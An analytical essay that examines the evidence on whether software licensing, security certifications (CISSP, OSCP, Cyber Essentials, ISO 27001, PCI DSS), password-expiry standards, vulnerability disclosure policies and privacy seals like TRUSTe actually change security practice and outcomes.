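Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and its board wanted help deciding what they should know. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society already had a joint committee compiling a guide to the field's core knowledge. In May 1999 ACM's Council declared its opposition to licensing software engineers because it considered licensing premature and ineffective against the problems of software quality and reliability.

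The ACM Council responded to the public safety problem by setting up two task forces, Communications of the ACM reported. One was to assess the work on core knowledge, and the other, under Nancy Leveson and John Knight, was to consider every option for safety-critical software. But the Council came to fear that helping the Texas board was becoming the joint committee's main purpose, according to a later account in the same magazine. In June 2000 the Council withdrew ACM from the committee.

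NSPE, which supported licensing, argued that people who build software systems for emergency dispatch, information security and power grids should meet the same kind of requirement as other engineers whose work affects the public. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anybody knew enough to write a useful exam. Structural engineers can learn established methods for calculating whether a beam will hold, but ACM's leaders doubted that software had an equivalent. Without one, a licence would assure the public of something the exam could not test. Even with an imperfect exam, though, a licence could make a named person accountable for a critical system.

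When NCEES approved the exam project, it noted that ten state boards had written in favour. NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organisations helped to develop the exam, and NCEES first offered it in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates over five sittings, in a country with well over a million software developers. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Only 19 people registered for April 2018, and NCEES announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019.

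IEEE-USA InSight blames part of the shortage of candidates on the general engineering exam they had to pass first, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. A more basic problem was that few of them had any reason to apply, because a developer could build almost anything without a licence. Investment advisers, by contrast, take the Series 66 because their job requires it. There were too few candidates to tell whether licensed developers would have written safer software, but the episode does show that a demanding exam attracts few people when neither the law nor employers require it.

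In February 2026 the IEEE Computer Society (2026) launched a more modest qualification, a voluntary certificate in the fundamentals of software engineering. The society is promoting it to employers as a way to identify suitable candidates.

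## Do security certifications lead to better security?

Few software developers wanted a licence, but security workers and their employers have adopted voluntary certificates. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires an approved certificate for many of its security jobs. Firms also pay to be certified themselves, often because a customer insists on it.

### What the personal certificates test

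ISC2's CISSP exam covers the whole field in eight areas, from risk management and network security to secure software development. Candidates answer 100 to 150 questions in three hours, and the computer adjusts the difficulty as they go. They also need five years of paid work in at least two of the areas, though a relevant degree can replace one of the years. To keep the certificate without retaking the exam, holders pay an annual fee and report 120 credits of continuing education every three years.

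The OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), from the training company OffSec, is an exam in breaking into computers. Candidates have nearly 24 hours to attack a set of machines on a private network and another 24 to write a report on how they got in. OffSec used to award only a certificate that never expires. Since November 2024 it has also given successful candidates the OSCP+, which expires after three years unless renewed.

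A CISSP holder has shown broad knowledge, and an OSCP holder has shown a practical skill. Both did so on a day set aside for the exam, whereas at work they usually have other tasks to do at the same time.

### Do certificate holders find more flaws?

The closest study to a direct test is *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the study for the point that manual review can be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several people.

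The sample is far too small to show whether certificates help. Even if exactly half of the 30 had held one, the usual calculation for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference gives

2.8 × √(0.25/15 + 0.25/15) ≈ 0.51

so holders would have had to find a given flaw about 75 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the others. A certificate could be well worth having and still fall short of that.

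Two later experiments suggest what certification would have to change, though neither studied certificates. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed code with two vulnerabilities. Eighty noticed that the code relied on a weak algorithm, 55 found the other flaw and 58 found neither. Developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than those who weren't. One participant admitted concentrating on the code's structure and readability instead of security. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 60 of 146 developers could not find a flaw even after the researchers warned them it was there.

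An exam might help people who can't recognise a flaw even when they look for it. People who could recognise it but aren't looking need whoever runs the review to tell them to look, which costs much less than a certificate.

No published study seems to give CISSP or OSCP holders and comparable non-holders the same realistic task. The case for personal certificates in security therefore rests on the content of the exams and on employers' faith in them. Certifiers could use their existing exam records to compare the later work of candidates who scored just above and just below the pass mark. These candidates know almost the same amount, so the comparison would show what the certificate adds beyond that knowledge.

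### Cyber Essentials

The evidence on organisations is better, though not by as much as their certifiers suggest. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect firms against common attacks from the internet. It has five controls:

- firewalls that allow only necessary and secure connections from the internet
- secure configuration, so that computers run only the services they need and have no careless settings
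- user access control, so that each account belongs to an authorised person and opens only what that person needs
- malware protection
- security update management, so that devices don't run software with known flaws for which a fix exists

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that runs Cyber Essentials with the science and technology department (DSIT), explains in its *Cyber Essentials brochure* how the scheme's controls were chosen. The designers assumed an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools. Outsiders suggested many more controls, and the designers asked whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker. They kept to five, partly because every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for firms.

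For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Firms must renew every year. In the twelve months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held the basic certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the total at fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 5 million eligible organisations. Assessors have applied a new version of the requirements to new certifications since 27 April 2026, according to GRC Solutions, a compliance company.

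The government's main evidence is DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), for which the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Of the certificate users, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91 per cent said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected.

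These are opinions, and organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators suspected overconfidence. Users did worry more about falling victim to an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7 for the others. Certification might have made them more aware of the risk, or worried firms might be more likely to apply. Users also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the certificate.

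The evaluators did not try to count attacks, because attacks on any one firm are infrequent and firms are reluctant to disclose them. They considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have reduced the selection effect, but chose to use a comparison group instead, partly because it was quicker. IASME, the company that delivers the scheme, sent the survey link to users, and firms that dislike a scheme are probably less inclined to answer a survey from the company that runs it.

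The technical evidence is stronger. In a 2015 assessment cited by DSIT, Such and colleagues found that the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of the internet-based vulnerabilities they considered, none of which would have been mitigated without the controls. This result applies to firms in which all five controls are working, which may not be true of a firm that has only completed a questionnaire.

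### The insurance figure

Most official accounts of Cyber Essentials state that certified firms make far fewer insurance claims. DSIT cites an NCSC estimate, from 2022 data, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 per cent fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In an October 2024 speech, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92 per cent and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security. The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview also gives the 92 per cent figure, but for organisations with the controls in place, which need not be certified.

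The comparison is weak evidence of what certification causes, because the two groups get their insurance in different ways. According to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, a page from a company that sells certification, a UK organisation with a turnover under £20 million gets £25,000 of free cover if it certifies the whole organisation and opts in. An uncertified firm has to buy cover, and firms that expect trouble are more willing to pay for it. A firm that got its policy free may also forget to claim on it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the effect could shrink.

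| Claims a year per 1,000 policies (invented) | Uncertified | Certified | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the insurer records them | 50 | 4 | 92% |
| If firms that buy cover run twice the normal risk | 25 | 4 | 84% |
| If certified firms also claim for only half their incidents | 25 | 8 | 68% |
| If certified firms would have had most of the controls anyway | 10 | 8 | 20% |

The 68 per cent would be the benefit of having the controls, and the 20 per cent would be the benefit of requiring a certificate from firms like those that already have one. Other biases could run the opposite way, since many certified firms work for the government or in finance and IT and may attract more attacks than the average firm. But I would not use 92 per cent as an estimate of either benefit. The insurer could produce a better estimate by comparing the same firms' claims before and after they certified.

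The NCSC promotes a case that is less prone to selection bias, because the firms did not volunteer. One of the UK's largest wealth management companies asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its partner network to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus, for which assessors tested their systems. Security incidents fell by around 80 per cent. There was no comparison group, though, so some of the fall might have happened without certification, especially if the company took other security measures at the same time, as companies worried about their partners' security tend to do.

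### ISO/IEC 27001

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, a firm decides which part of its business to certify, assesses the risks there, and chooses controls to deal with them. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, but the firm can leave some out if it justifies the omission. Auditors check that the firm follows this process, returning every year and recertifying it every three years. Two certified firms can therefore have quite different defences.

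Research on ISO 27001 certification has mostly looked at profits and share prices, which reflect what customers and investors think of it. There seems to be no good study of whether certification reduces breaches. There is a hint in the DSIT survey, where 42 per cent of the 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said that they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 29 to 55 per cent. Some of those firms may have had good reasons, such as an isolated network that cannot take updates. Still, a customer cannot safely assume that a supplier with an ISO 27001 certificate installs its security updates.

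### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle card payments. It has twelve main requirements, which assessors check through more than 400 test procedures. The council that publishes the standard, PCI SSC, says it leaves enforcement to the card companies and banks.

Firms must pass an assessment every year. Verizon, which sells such assessments, has also checked firms some months before their next one was due. Nearly all of them had passed a previous assessment, so the results show how many still had every control in place. The figures up to 2017 come from Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* and the rest from its *2024 Payment Security Report*.

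| Year | Fully compliant between audits |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2013 | 20.0% |
| 2014 | 37.1% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

Even in the best year, nearly half of the firms had let something lapse. The trend is less clear, because Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments it sees, and the mix of firms changes from year to year. The dates of the early figures are also uncertain, since eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) gives 11.1 per cent as the figure for 2013.

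Roughly half of the jump in compliance in 2020 came from a change in which firms were in the sample, if the regional shares in Verizon's *The State of Compliance* (2022) count firms. The Asia-Pacific region's share of the data rose from 9.3 to 23 per cent that year, and firms there were far more compliant than others (87 per cent in 2019 and 85 per cent in 2020). On that assumption, compliance in the rest of the world rose from about 22 to 31 per cent. With the 2019 mix of regions, the 2020 total would have been about 36 per cent instead of 43.

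The 2023 figure also comes from a small sample, probably 63 firms, of which nine were fully compliant. I infer this from the shares Verizon gives for the twelve requirements that year, which are all multiples of one sixty-third. With so few firms, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 per cent. Verizon also suggests that preparing for version 4.0 of the standard distracted firms from keeping up with the old one.

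Full compliance is also a strict test. If a firm has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping each of 400 items in place, and lapses are independent, its chance of keeping them all is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The average firm in 2023 was missing 4.5 per cent of its controls, a smaller share than in 2019, even though twice as many firms were fully compliant in 2019. Nearly all the firms in the sample had let some of the standard's requirements lapse after the audit, but most had not abandoned it.

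Firms most often fell short on the requirement to test systems and networks regularly, which only 47.6 per cent fully met in 2023, while 90.5 per cent met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit. Encryption can be left running once an engineer has set it up, but somebody has to find time for each round of testing. The 2018 report found that 40 per cent of organisations measured their compliance only once a year, for the assessment.

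It is less clear whether lapses lead to breaches. PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security* reports that Verizon found no breached organisation that was fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about half of all firms were not fully compliant, and investigators look for a failed control after a breach. The 2018 report has a more useful comparison. Two thirds of firms assessed after a breach met the firewall requirement, compared with 81.1 per cent of firms generally. This is consistent with firewalls helping, but firms that neglect their firewalls probably neglect other things too.

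### Hospitals and symbolic adoption

Researchers have studied American hospitals more closely, because records show both the security technology they bought and the breaches they suffered. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted 938 breaches. The study aimed to distinguish substantive adopters, which build security into daily work, from symbolic adopters, which buy it for appearances. Symbolic adoption is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

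Symbolic adopters can't be observed directly, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach rates changed over time. Hospitals in the worse group tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller hospital chains, much as the researchers had expected of symbolic adopters. They had not expected teaching hospitals to be more likely to fall in the better group, but they were.

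The researchers measured security investment by counting technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. Across all hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach in 2005, with no sign that this link weakened in later years. Among the supposed symbolic adopters, the odds associated with each extra technology grew by about 6 per cent a year. Among the substantive adopters they did not change significantly, although the researchers had predicted that breaches would fall at these hospitals.

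Security technology probably doesn't itself cause breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new systems may attract hackers. Hospitals with better technology may also notice breaches that others miss, and hospitals with more patient data have more reason to buy the technology.

The label "symbolic" needs caution, because the model put hospitals in that group based on their breaches, not because anyone had seen them neglect their security. It estimated that by 2013 these hospitals were 38 percentage points more likely than the others to have a breach in a given year. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals (2.1 per cent) had one in 2013, so if the model is right, the symbolic group can hardly have included more than 5 or 6 per cent of hospitals. Being for-profit multiplied the odds of being in the group by about 83, which suggests to me that the model may have picked out a few unlucky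 or careless hospital companies. A breach at one hospital was also counted as a breach at every hospital in the same chain, so a single incident could add dozens to the total.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested something closer to a certificate. The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to meeting a set of "meaningful use" standards, which included a review of their security risks. They matched attesting hospitals with similar ones that had not attested, and compared how breaches changed in each group.

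| Type of breach | In the short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link | No link |

This design handles selection much better than the insurance figure does, but it matches hospitals only on measured characteristics. A hospital with an energetic new security chief might still attest earlier and suffer fewer breaches because of that chief. The early rise in accidental breaches may come from staff struggling with new systems, or from hospitals starting to record mistakes they used to overlook.

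Hospitals with weak security may gain the most from compliance. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance improved actual security in hospitals without mature security operations but made no difference in those with them. Similarly, a basic licensing requirement for midwives helped because many of them had little training.

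### What makes a scheme more likely to work

None of these schemes has a well-measured effect on breaches across ordinary firms, but those with more encouraging results share some features. One is a short list of specific technical controls. An assessor can check whether a firm has installed its updates, and it is easier to measure the effect of updates than that of a management system. Murciano-Goroff (2019) collected data on the web servers of 213,810 American companies and found that those running older software were more likely to suffer hacking and data breaches. Some of that link may exist because careful firms update promptly and also do everything else well, but it at least concerns updating, which Cyber Essentials requires. A long list can spread effort over items that add little, which was probably true of PCI DSS's old rule on changing passwords.

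Testing matters because firms seem to be poor judges of their own security. In the DSIT survey, certified and uncertified firms were equally confident. The wealth manager in the NCSC's example asked for the tested version of the certificate. Annual testing has limits, though. PCI DSS requires specific controls and uses outside assessors, but firms still let controls lapse after the assessor leaves. Assessors would learn more if they came without notice or scanned a firm's internet-facing systems throughout the year.

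Certification also depends on someone asking for it. In the DSIT survey, 35 per cent of users gave government contracts as their main reason for first certifying, and a third of the contracts users had signed in the previous year required it. Like a law that makes certification compulsory, a buyer's requirement brings in firms with an incentive to comply only on paper, which is another argument for testing. Few buyers know whether the requirement works. Only 8 per cent of users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers, and 57 per cent said it was too hard to judge.

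An insurer is better placed to judge whether the controls work, because it pays when they fail and has claims records for firms with and without them. A large buyer could also learn a good deal at little cost. If it has 2,800 suppliers to certify and cannot do them all at once, it could choose at random which half to certify first and compare the number of incidents in the two halves over a year.

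## How long does a changed standard take to change practice?

Many standards, including PCI DSS, used to call for regular password changes, often every 90 days. Researchers began to undermine this advice around 2010, and authorities reversed it in the United States in 2017 and in Germany in 2020. One research team surveyed German companies before and after the 2020 reversal, so we can estimate how fast a new norm reaches the systems engineers run.

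### The case against regular changes

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, give two justifications for the old rule that passwords must expire. If somebody leaked a list of passwords, most would probably be out of date before an attacker got it. An attacker guessing passwords would also need more time or computing power to succeed before the next change.

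Both arguments are weaker than they sound. Suppose an attacker needs a year to try every possible password for an account. If the user never changes the password, the attacker will certainly get in within the year. If the user picks a new random password every quarter, the attacker can try a quarter of the possibilities against each one, and the chance of success is still

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

so even ideal changes would stop only about a third of these attacks. Changes do less against theft, because thieves act quickly. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study by the security firm Agari in which attackers used half of the stolen credentials within twelve hours. Under a 90-day rule, a password stolen at a random moment has about a 1 in 180 chance of expiring in that time.

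Studies from 2010 onwards found that when people change a password, many make a small alteration to the old one or reuse one from another account, so an attacker who knows the old password can often guess the new one. People also forget new passwords, and four of the German respondents said that staff had written theirs down. The Swiss government's NCSC compares a password to a door lock, which people replace when they have lost a key or suspect that someone has copied it, not every few months as a precaution.

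Regular password changes have some value, because they can stop an attacker who tries only the exact password from an old leak.

### The new advice

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, changed its password advice in 2017. In SP 800-63B, it advised that organisations "SHOULD NOT" make people change passwords arbitrarily, for example at fixed intervals (quoted in von Stetten, 2025, *BSI Password Recommendation*). In documents like this, "should not" is a recommendation and "shall not" is a prohibition for anyone who claims to follow the standard. NIST's 2025 revision strengthened the wording to "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password.

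Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a yearly compendium of security advice. The 2019 edition recommended changing passwords at appropriate intervals. In February 2020 the BSI advised firms to ask for a change only when they had a valid reason, not just because time had passed. It told them to look instead for signs of compromise, such as logins from two places at once, and to consider regular changes only if they couldn't do that.

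German companies have no legal duty to follow the compendium, but it is one route to ISO 27001 certification. Certified firms must recertify every three years, so Gerlitz and colleagues reason that a change in the compendium should reach those firms within that time. The authorities had been slower, with NIST acting seven years after the 2010 studies and the BSI ten years after.

### What German companies did

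The team recruited people responsible for authentication through the BSI's newsletter and asked them to describe their companies' password policies. The first survey took place a few months before the BSI changed its advice.

| Survey | Companies | Mentioned forced regular changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | 54 | 39 | 72% |
| Autumn 2020 | 52 | 27 | 52% |
| Early 2022 | 63 | 22 | 35% |
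| January 2023 | 80 | 28 | 35% |

The share fell by 37 percentage points in about three and a quarter years, or 11 points a year. Each year, about a fifth of the companies that still had the rule dropped it. The fall seems to have stopped after early 2022, but the samples are so small that chance could easily hide a further drop of several points. Some firms that kept the rule relaxed it. A third of respondents reported a 90-day limit in 2019, compared with 6 per cent in 2023.

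People leave things out when they describe a policy from memory. In 2023 the researchers also asked directly about forced changes, and 45 per cent of respondents said their company had them. The paper's conclusion compares this figure with the 72 per cent from 2019, but the 2019 survey had no such question, so the comparison understates the fall. If respondents left out forced changes as often in 2019 as in 2023, the share fell from about 82 to 45 per cent. At that pace, it would drop below one in ten around 2031.

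German companies in general may well change more slowly than those surveyed. The respondents subscribed to a security newsletter from the agency that had changed the rule, yet a quarter didn't know about the change eight months later. Each survey also reached mostly different companies. The share with at least 1,000 employees fell from 46 to 29 per cent, though company size made no significant difference to whether a firm had the rule in 2023.

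### What websites did

Nobody seems to have measured forced password changes across a large number of websites, which would require keeping accounts open for months. But researchers have measured how far sites follow the newer advice on choosing passwords, which is to block common ones and not require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols.

Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, tested 120 of the most popular sites and found that 13 per cent followed all the relevant advice. Of the 120 sites, 71 accepted all 40 of the very common passwords tested, and 54 still required particular types of character.

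Alroomi and Li (2023), in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, wrote a program that tried to open accounts with selected passwords and inferred each site's rules from the passwords the site accepted. In December 2021 it gave usable results for 20,119 sites, and Alroomi and Li compared those sites' rules with successive versions of NIST's guidelines.

| NIST guidelines | Sites with rules that satisfied them |
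|---|---|
| 1985, lowest level | 16.7% |
| 2004, lowest level | 42.1% |
| 2017, recommendations ("should") | 30.8% |
| 2017, requirements ("shall") | 1.8% |

NIST's 2017 password requirements include a minimum length of eight characters and a check against known bad passwords. Four and a half years after NIST published them, 1.8 per cent of sites complied, an increase of at most 0.4 points a year. Among the top 10,000 sites, 3.9 per cent complied.

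The 30.8 per cent figure for the recommendations probably overstates their influence, because many of them tell sites to stop restricting what people type, and a site that has never had any rules already complies. The most common policy, on 8.3 per cent of sites, was to accept any password, even a single character. Removing a rule is also easy, whereas an engineer has to build or switch on a check against bad passwords.

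### Why firms kept the old rule

In the 2023 German survey, 36 people explained why their company still forced password changes, and some gave more than one reason. Seventeen said that the changes improved security. Some of these companies were slow to learn that the standard had changed, but others knew and disagreed, or kept the rule to compensate for an old system until they could replace it.

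Twelve answers mentioned a demand from someone else, five from outside institutions (including the card industry through PCI DSS), three from customers and four from inside the company. A firm facing two conflicting standards has good reason to follow whichever one somebody checks. It can ignore the BSI's "should" without penalty, but it could lose a customer by breaking a contract. One respondent was already dropping the rule but still had to convince the auditor. NIST's move from "should not" to "shall not" may help, because an auditor who works from the NIST text now has a reason to object to forced changes.

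Auditors and administrators can also go on believing that the old rule applies. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (2024), a comment to NIST, Matt Hickford wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry, seven years after it had stopped. This is one person's impression, but 23 per cent of the German respondents also regarded regular changes as best practice in 2023.

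The BSI had told firms to replace the rule with checks for compromised passwords, which were harder to implement. Of the 66 people who answered a question about detecting compromised passwords, 25 said their company had no technical check. They blamed technical difficulties, organisational obstacles and a lack of time or money. Thirteen of the 25 companies with a technical check still forced password changes, compared with 20 of the 25 without one. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for several tests, but it is what one would expect if the lack of a check was one reason companies kept the rule. Gerlitz and colleagues also found the BSI's guidance on these checks very vague.

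Practice can change within several years when the replacement is easy to adopt, as it did with HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In 2015, when the web's standards body urged sites to adopt HTTPS, about 32 per cent of the pages that Firefox users visited supported it. A new organisation, Let's Encrypt, then began issuing the necessary certificates for free. By 2022 nearly 80 per cent of servers supported HTTPS.

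Software defaults can delay a norm or spread it quickly. The most common minimum password length in Alroomi and Li's data was five characters, and 85 per cent of a sample of 500 sites with that minimum ran on the shopping platform Shopify, which used five as its default. Alroomi and Li estimate that Shopify could bring up to a third of all the sites they studied into line with the recommended minimum by changing that default. The German software vendor d.vinci, citing the BSI, had required users to choose a new password every 90 days. It scheduled the end of this rule for May 2021, 15 months after the BSI dropped it. The change covered all users except those who signed in through their employer's own login system, whether or not their employers had heard of the new advice.

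Administrators do not seem to copy whole password policies from each other. Gerlitz, Häring and Smith (2021), in *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*, found at most seven identical policies among 64 from German companies, even when comparing only the main elements. Alroomi and Li counted 11,184 different policies on 20,119 sites. Old rules survive more through neglect than through copying, and five of the 36 German respondents gave inertia as the reason.

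Administrators may also have kept forced password changes because they feared blame, but there is no direct evidence for this. Fear of blame isn't among the survey's categories of reasons, though few people would volunteer it. Administrators do have an incentive to keep the rule. If an attacker gets in with an old password, an administrator who dropped the rule will have to explain why, while nobody is likely to trace a break-in to the weak passwords that the rule encouraged. Engineers may also lack the authority to drop it. One chief executive insisted on forced changes against the advice of the company's own security department, and better information for engineers would not have changed that.

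### Disclosure of vulnerabilities

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a norm under which an outsider who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor fixes it, often within 30 to 90 days, and then one or both of them publish the details. A vendor that wants such reports needs to publish a policy that says where to send them and, ideally, promises not to sue the finder.

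The promise matters because reporting a flaw can be risky. In 2018, a researcher used the City of York Council's advertised reporting programme to tell it that its recycling app exposed users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*).

ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard first published in 2014, sets out how vendors should receive reports of security flaws and publish the results, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they should handle those reports internally. Publication alone did not make vendors adopt these procedures. Panesar and colleagues, who check the makers of popular internet-connected consumer products every year, found that in 2018 only 9.7 per cent had a way for researchers to report flaws.

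The norm spread much faster in the US government. According to JD Supra, federal agencies had no consistent approach in late 2019, though a few, such as the Defense Department, already ran programmes. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue compulsory orders to civilian agencies, gave them 180 days to publish a policy. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* recommended the ISO standards as models and came with a template. Each policy had to cover at least one system at first and every internet-facing system within two years. Agencies had to post their policies at the same address on their websites so that CISA could scan for them automatically.

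Duo's *Majority of U.S. Government Agencies Have Launched VDPs* reports that soon after the deadline, over 90 per cent of cabinet-level agencies had complied. By 2023, all 101 agencies under the order had a vulnerability disclosure policy, and more than 93 per cent had brought all their systems into its scope, according to FedScoop's *CISA still working with some agencies to fully follow federal vulnerability disclosure*.

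Manufacturers of consumer products have been much slower. The share with a policy rose to 27.1 per cent in 2022, then fell to 24.0 per cent in 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their list. It reached 40.5 per cent (199 of 491) in 2025. Companies new to the list lower the figure, since only 16 of the 68 added in 2025 had a policy.

| Norm and group | Earlier | Later | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
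| Disclosure policy, US civilian agencies | A few, 2020 | 100%, 2023 | About 30 |
| No forced password changes mentioned, German companies | 28%, 2019 | 65%, 2023 | 11 |
| HTTPS, web | 32%, 2015 | 80%, 2022 | 7 |
| Disclosure policy, consumer device makers | 10%, 2018 | 41%, 2025 | 4 |

The samples in this table are too dissimilar for small differences to mean much. But the same norm spread about seven times faster where one body could require it, set a deadline and check the result.

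Law has had a less obvious effect. Since April 2024 the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required makers of connected products to publish how to report security flaws and when reporters can expect a response. The share of makers with a reporting policy rose by almost 12 points in the year the rules took effect. But the share had dipped after 2022, and measured from that year the rise has averaged 4.5 points a year, about the same as in the four years before 2022.

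The effect is easier to see in shops, because the law also covers retailers. In 2025, 86 per cent of the popular makers in the sampled British shops had a policy, against about 77 per cent in American and other European shops, and three British chains reached 100 per cent. American shops had improved by 32 percentage points in a year without a similar law. This may be because manufacturers that sell the same product everywhere wrote one policy for all their markets. A change in the sample may also explain part of the rise, because the researchers had begun to count no more than 15 makers per shop, and the best-selling brands are probably more likely to have a policy.

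Bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd receive and sort reports of flaws for vendors, and often manage payments to the people who find them. They make the norm easier to adopt, but only 39 of the 199 device makers with a policy used one, and 44 of all 491 makers paid bounties. CISA provides agencies with a shared platform, which 40 agency programmes were using by 2023.

Some of this adoption is only on paper. Of the 491 makers, 136 gave both a policy and a timescale for responding, as the British law requires. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the page no longer existed. Katie Moussouris, who helped to develop the Pentagon's first bug bounty, warned in Duo's report that agencies were publishing policies without the staff to handle the reports they received. Of the more than 7,000 submissions agencies sorted through on CISA's platform in 2023,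 15 per cent were valid, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Agencies fixed 872 flaws that year, 78 per cent more than in 2022.

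## Do privacy seals and privacy certificates change what gets built?

Visitors to a website can't easily check what it does with their data. In the late 1990s, organisations such as TRUSTe offered to check for them, and charged approved sites to display a seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular sites and found that those with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

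### Trust seals

Economists call this adverse selection. One side of a deal knows something the other can't see, and the terms appeal most to the people the other side would rather avoid. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good ones to buy generous car insurance. Similarly, a seal appeals most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, and if the certifier checks very little, such a site can get one as easily as any other.

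To measure trustworthiness independently of TRUSTe's own checks, Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages sent to that address. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. BBBOnLine, the other certifier in the table, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles consumer complaints.

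| Sites | Number | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. But 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance that it was trustworthy from 97.5 to 94.6 per cent on seeing the seal.

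If TRUSTe had given its 924 seals to sites at random, about 23 of those sites would have failed, so the 50 that did are well beyond chance. The gap persisted when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

The tests did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, though, which put no limit on how many emails a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, passed on an address that then received 485 emails in a week, and its privacy policy allowed this. Edelman replies that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good practice. LaRose and Rifon looked at privacy more directly in an earlier study that Edelman cites. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

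TRUSTe (2006) replied that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8 per cent of the sites that earned a seal were untrustworthy when they applied, and TRUSTe's demands reduced this to 5.4 per cent. The seal would have improved those sites, but they would still be less trustworthy than average as a group. However, a site can rewrite its policy without changing what it does with data, and TRUSTe's figure does not distinguish changes in policy from changes in practice.

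TRUSTe's record on enforcement was poor. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found no problem. New York's attorney general later showed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to. TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict, because its income came from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year.

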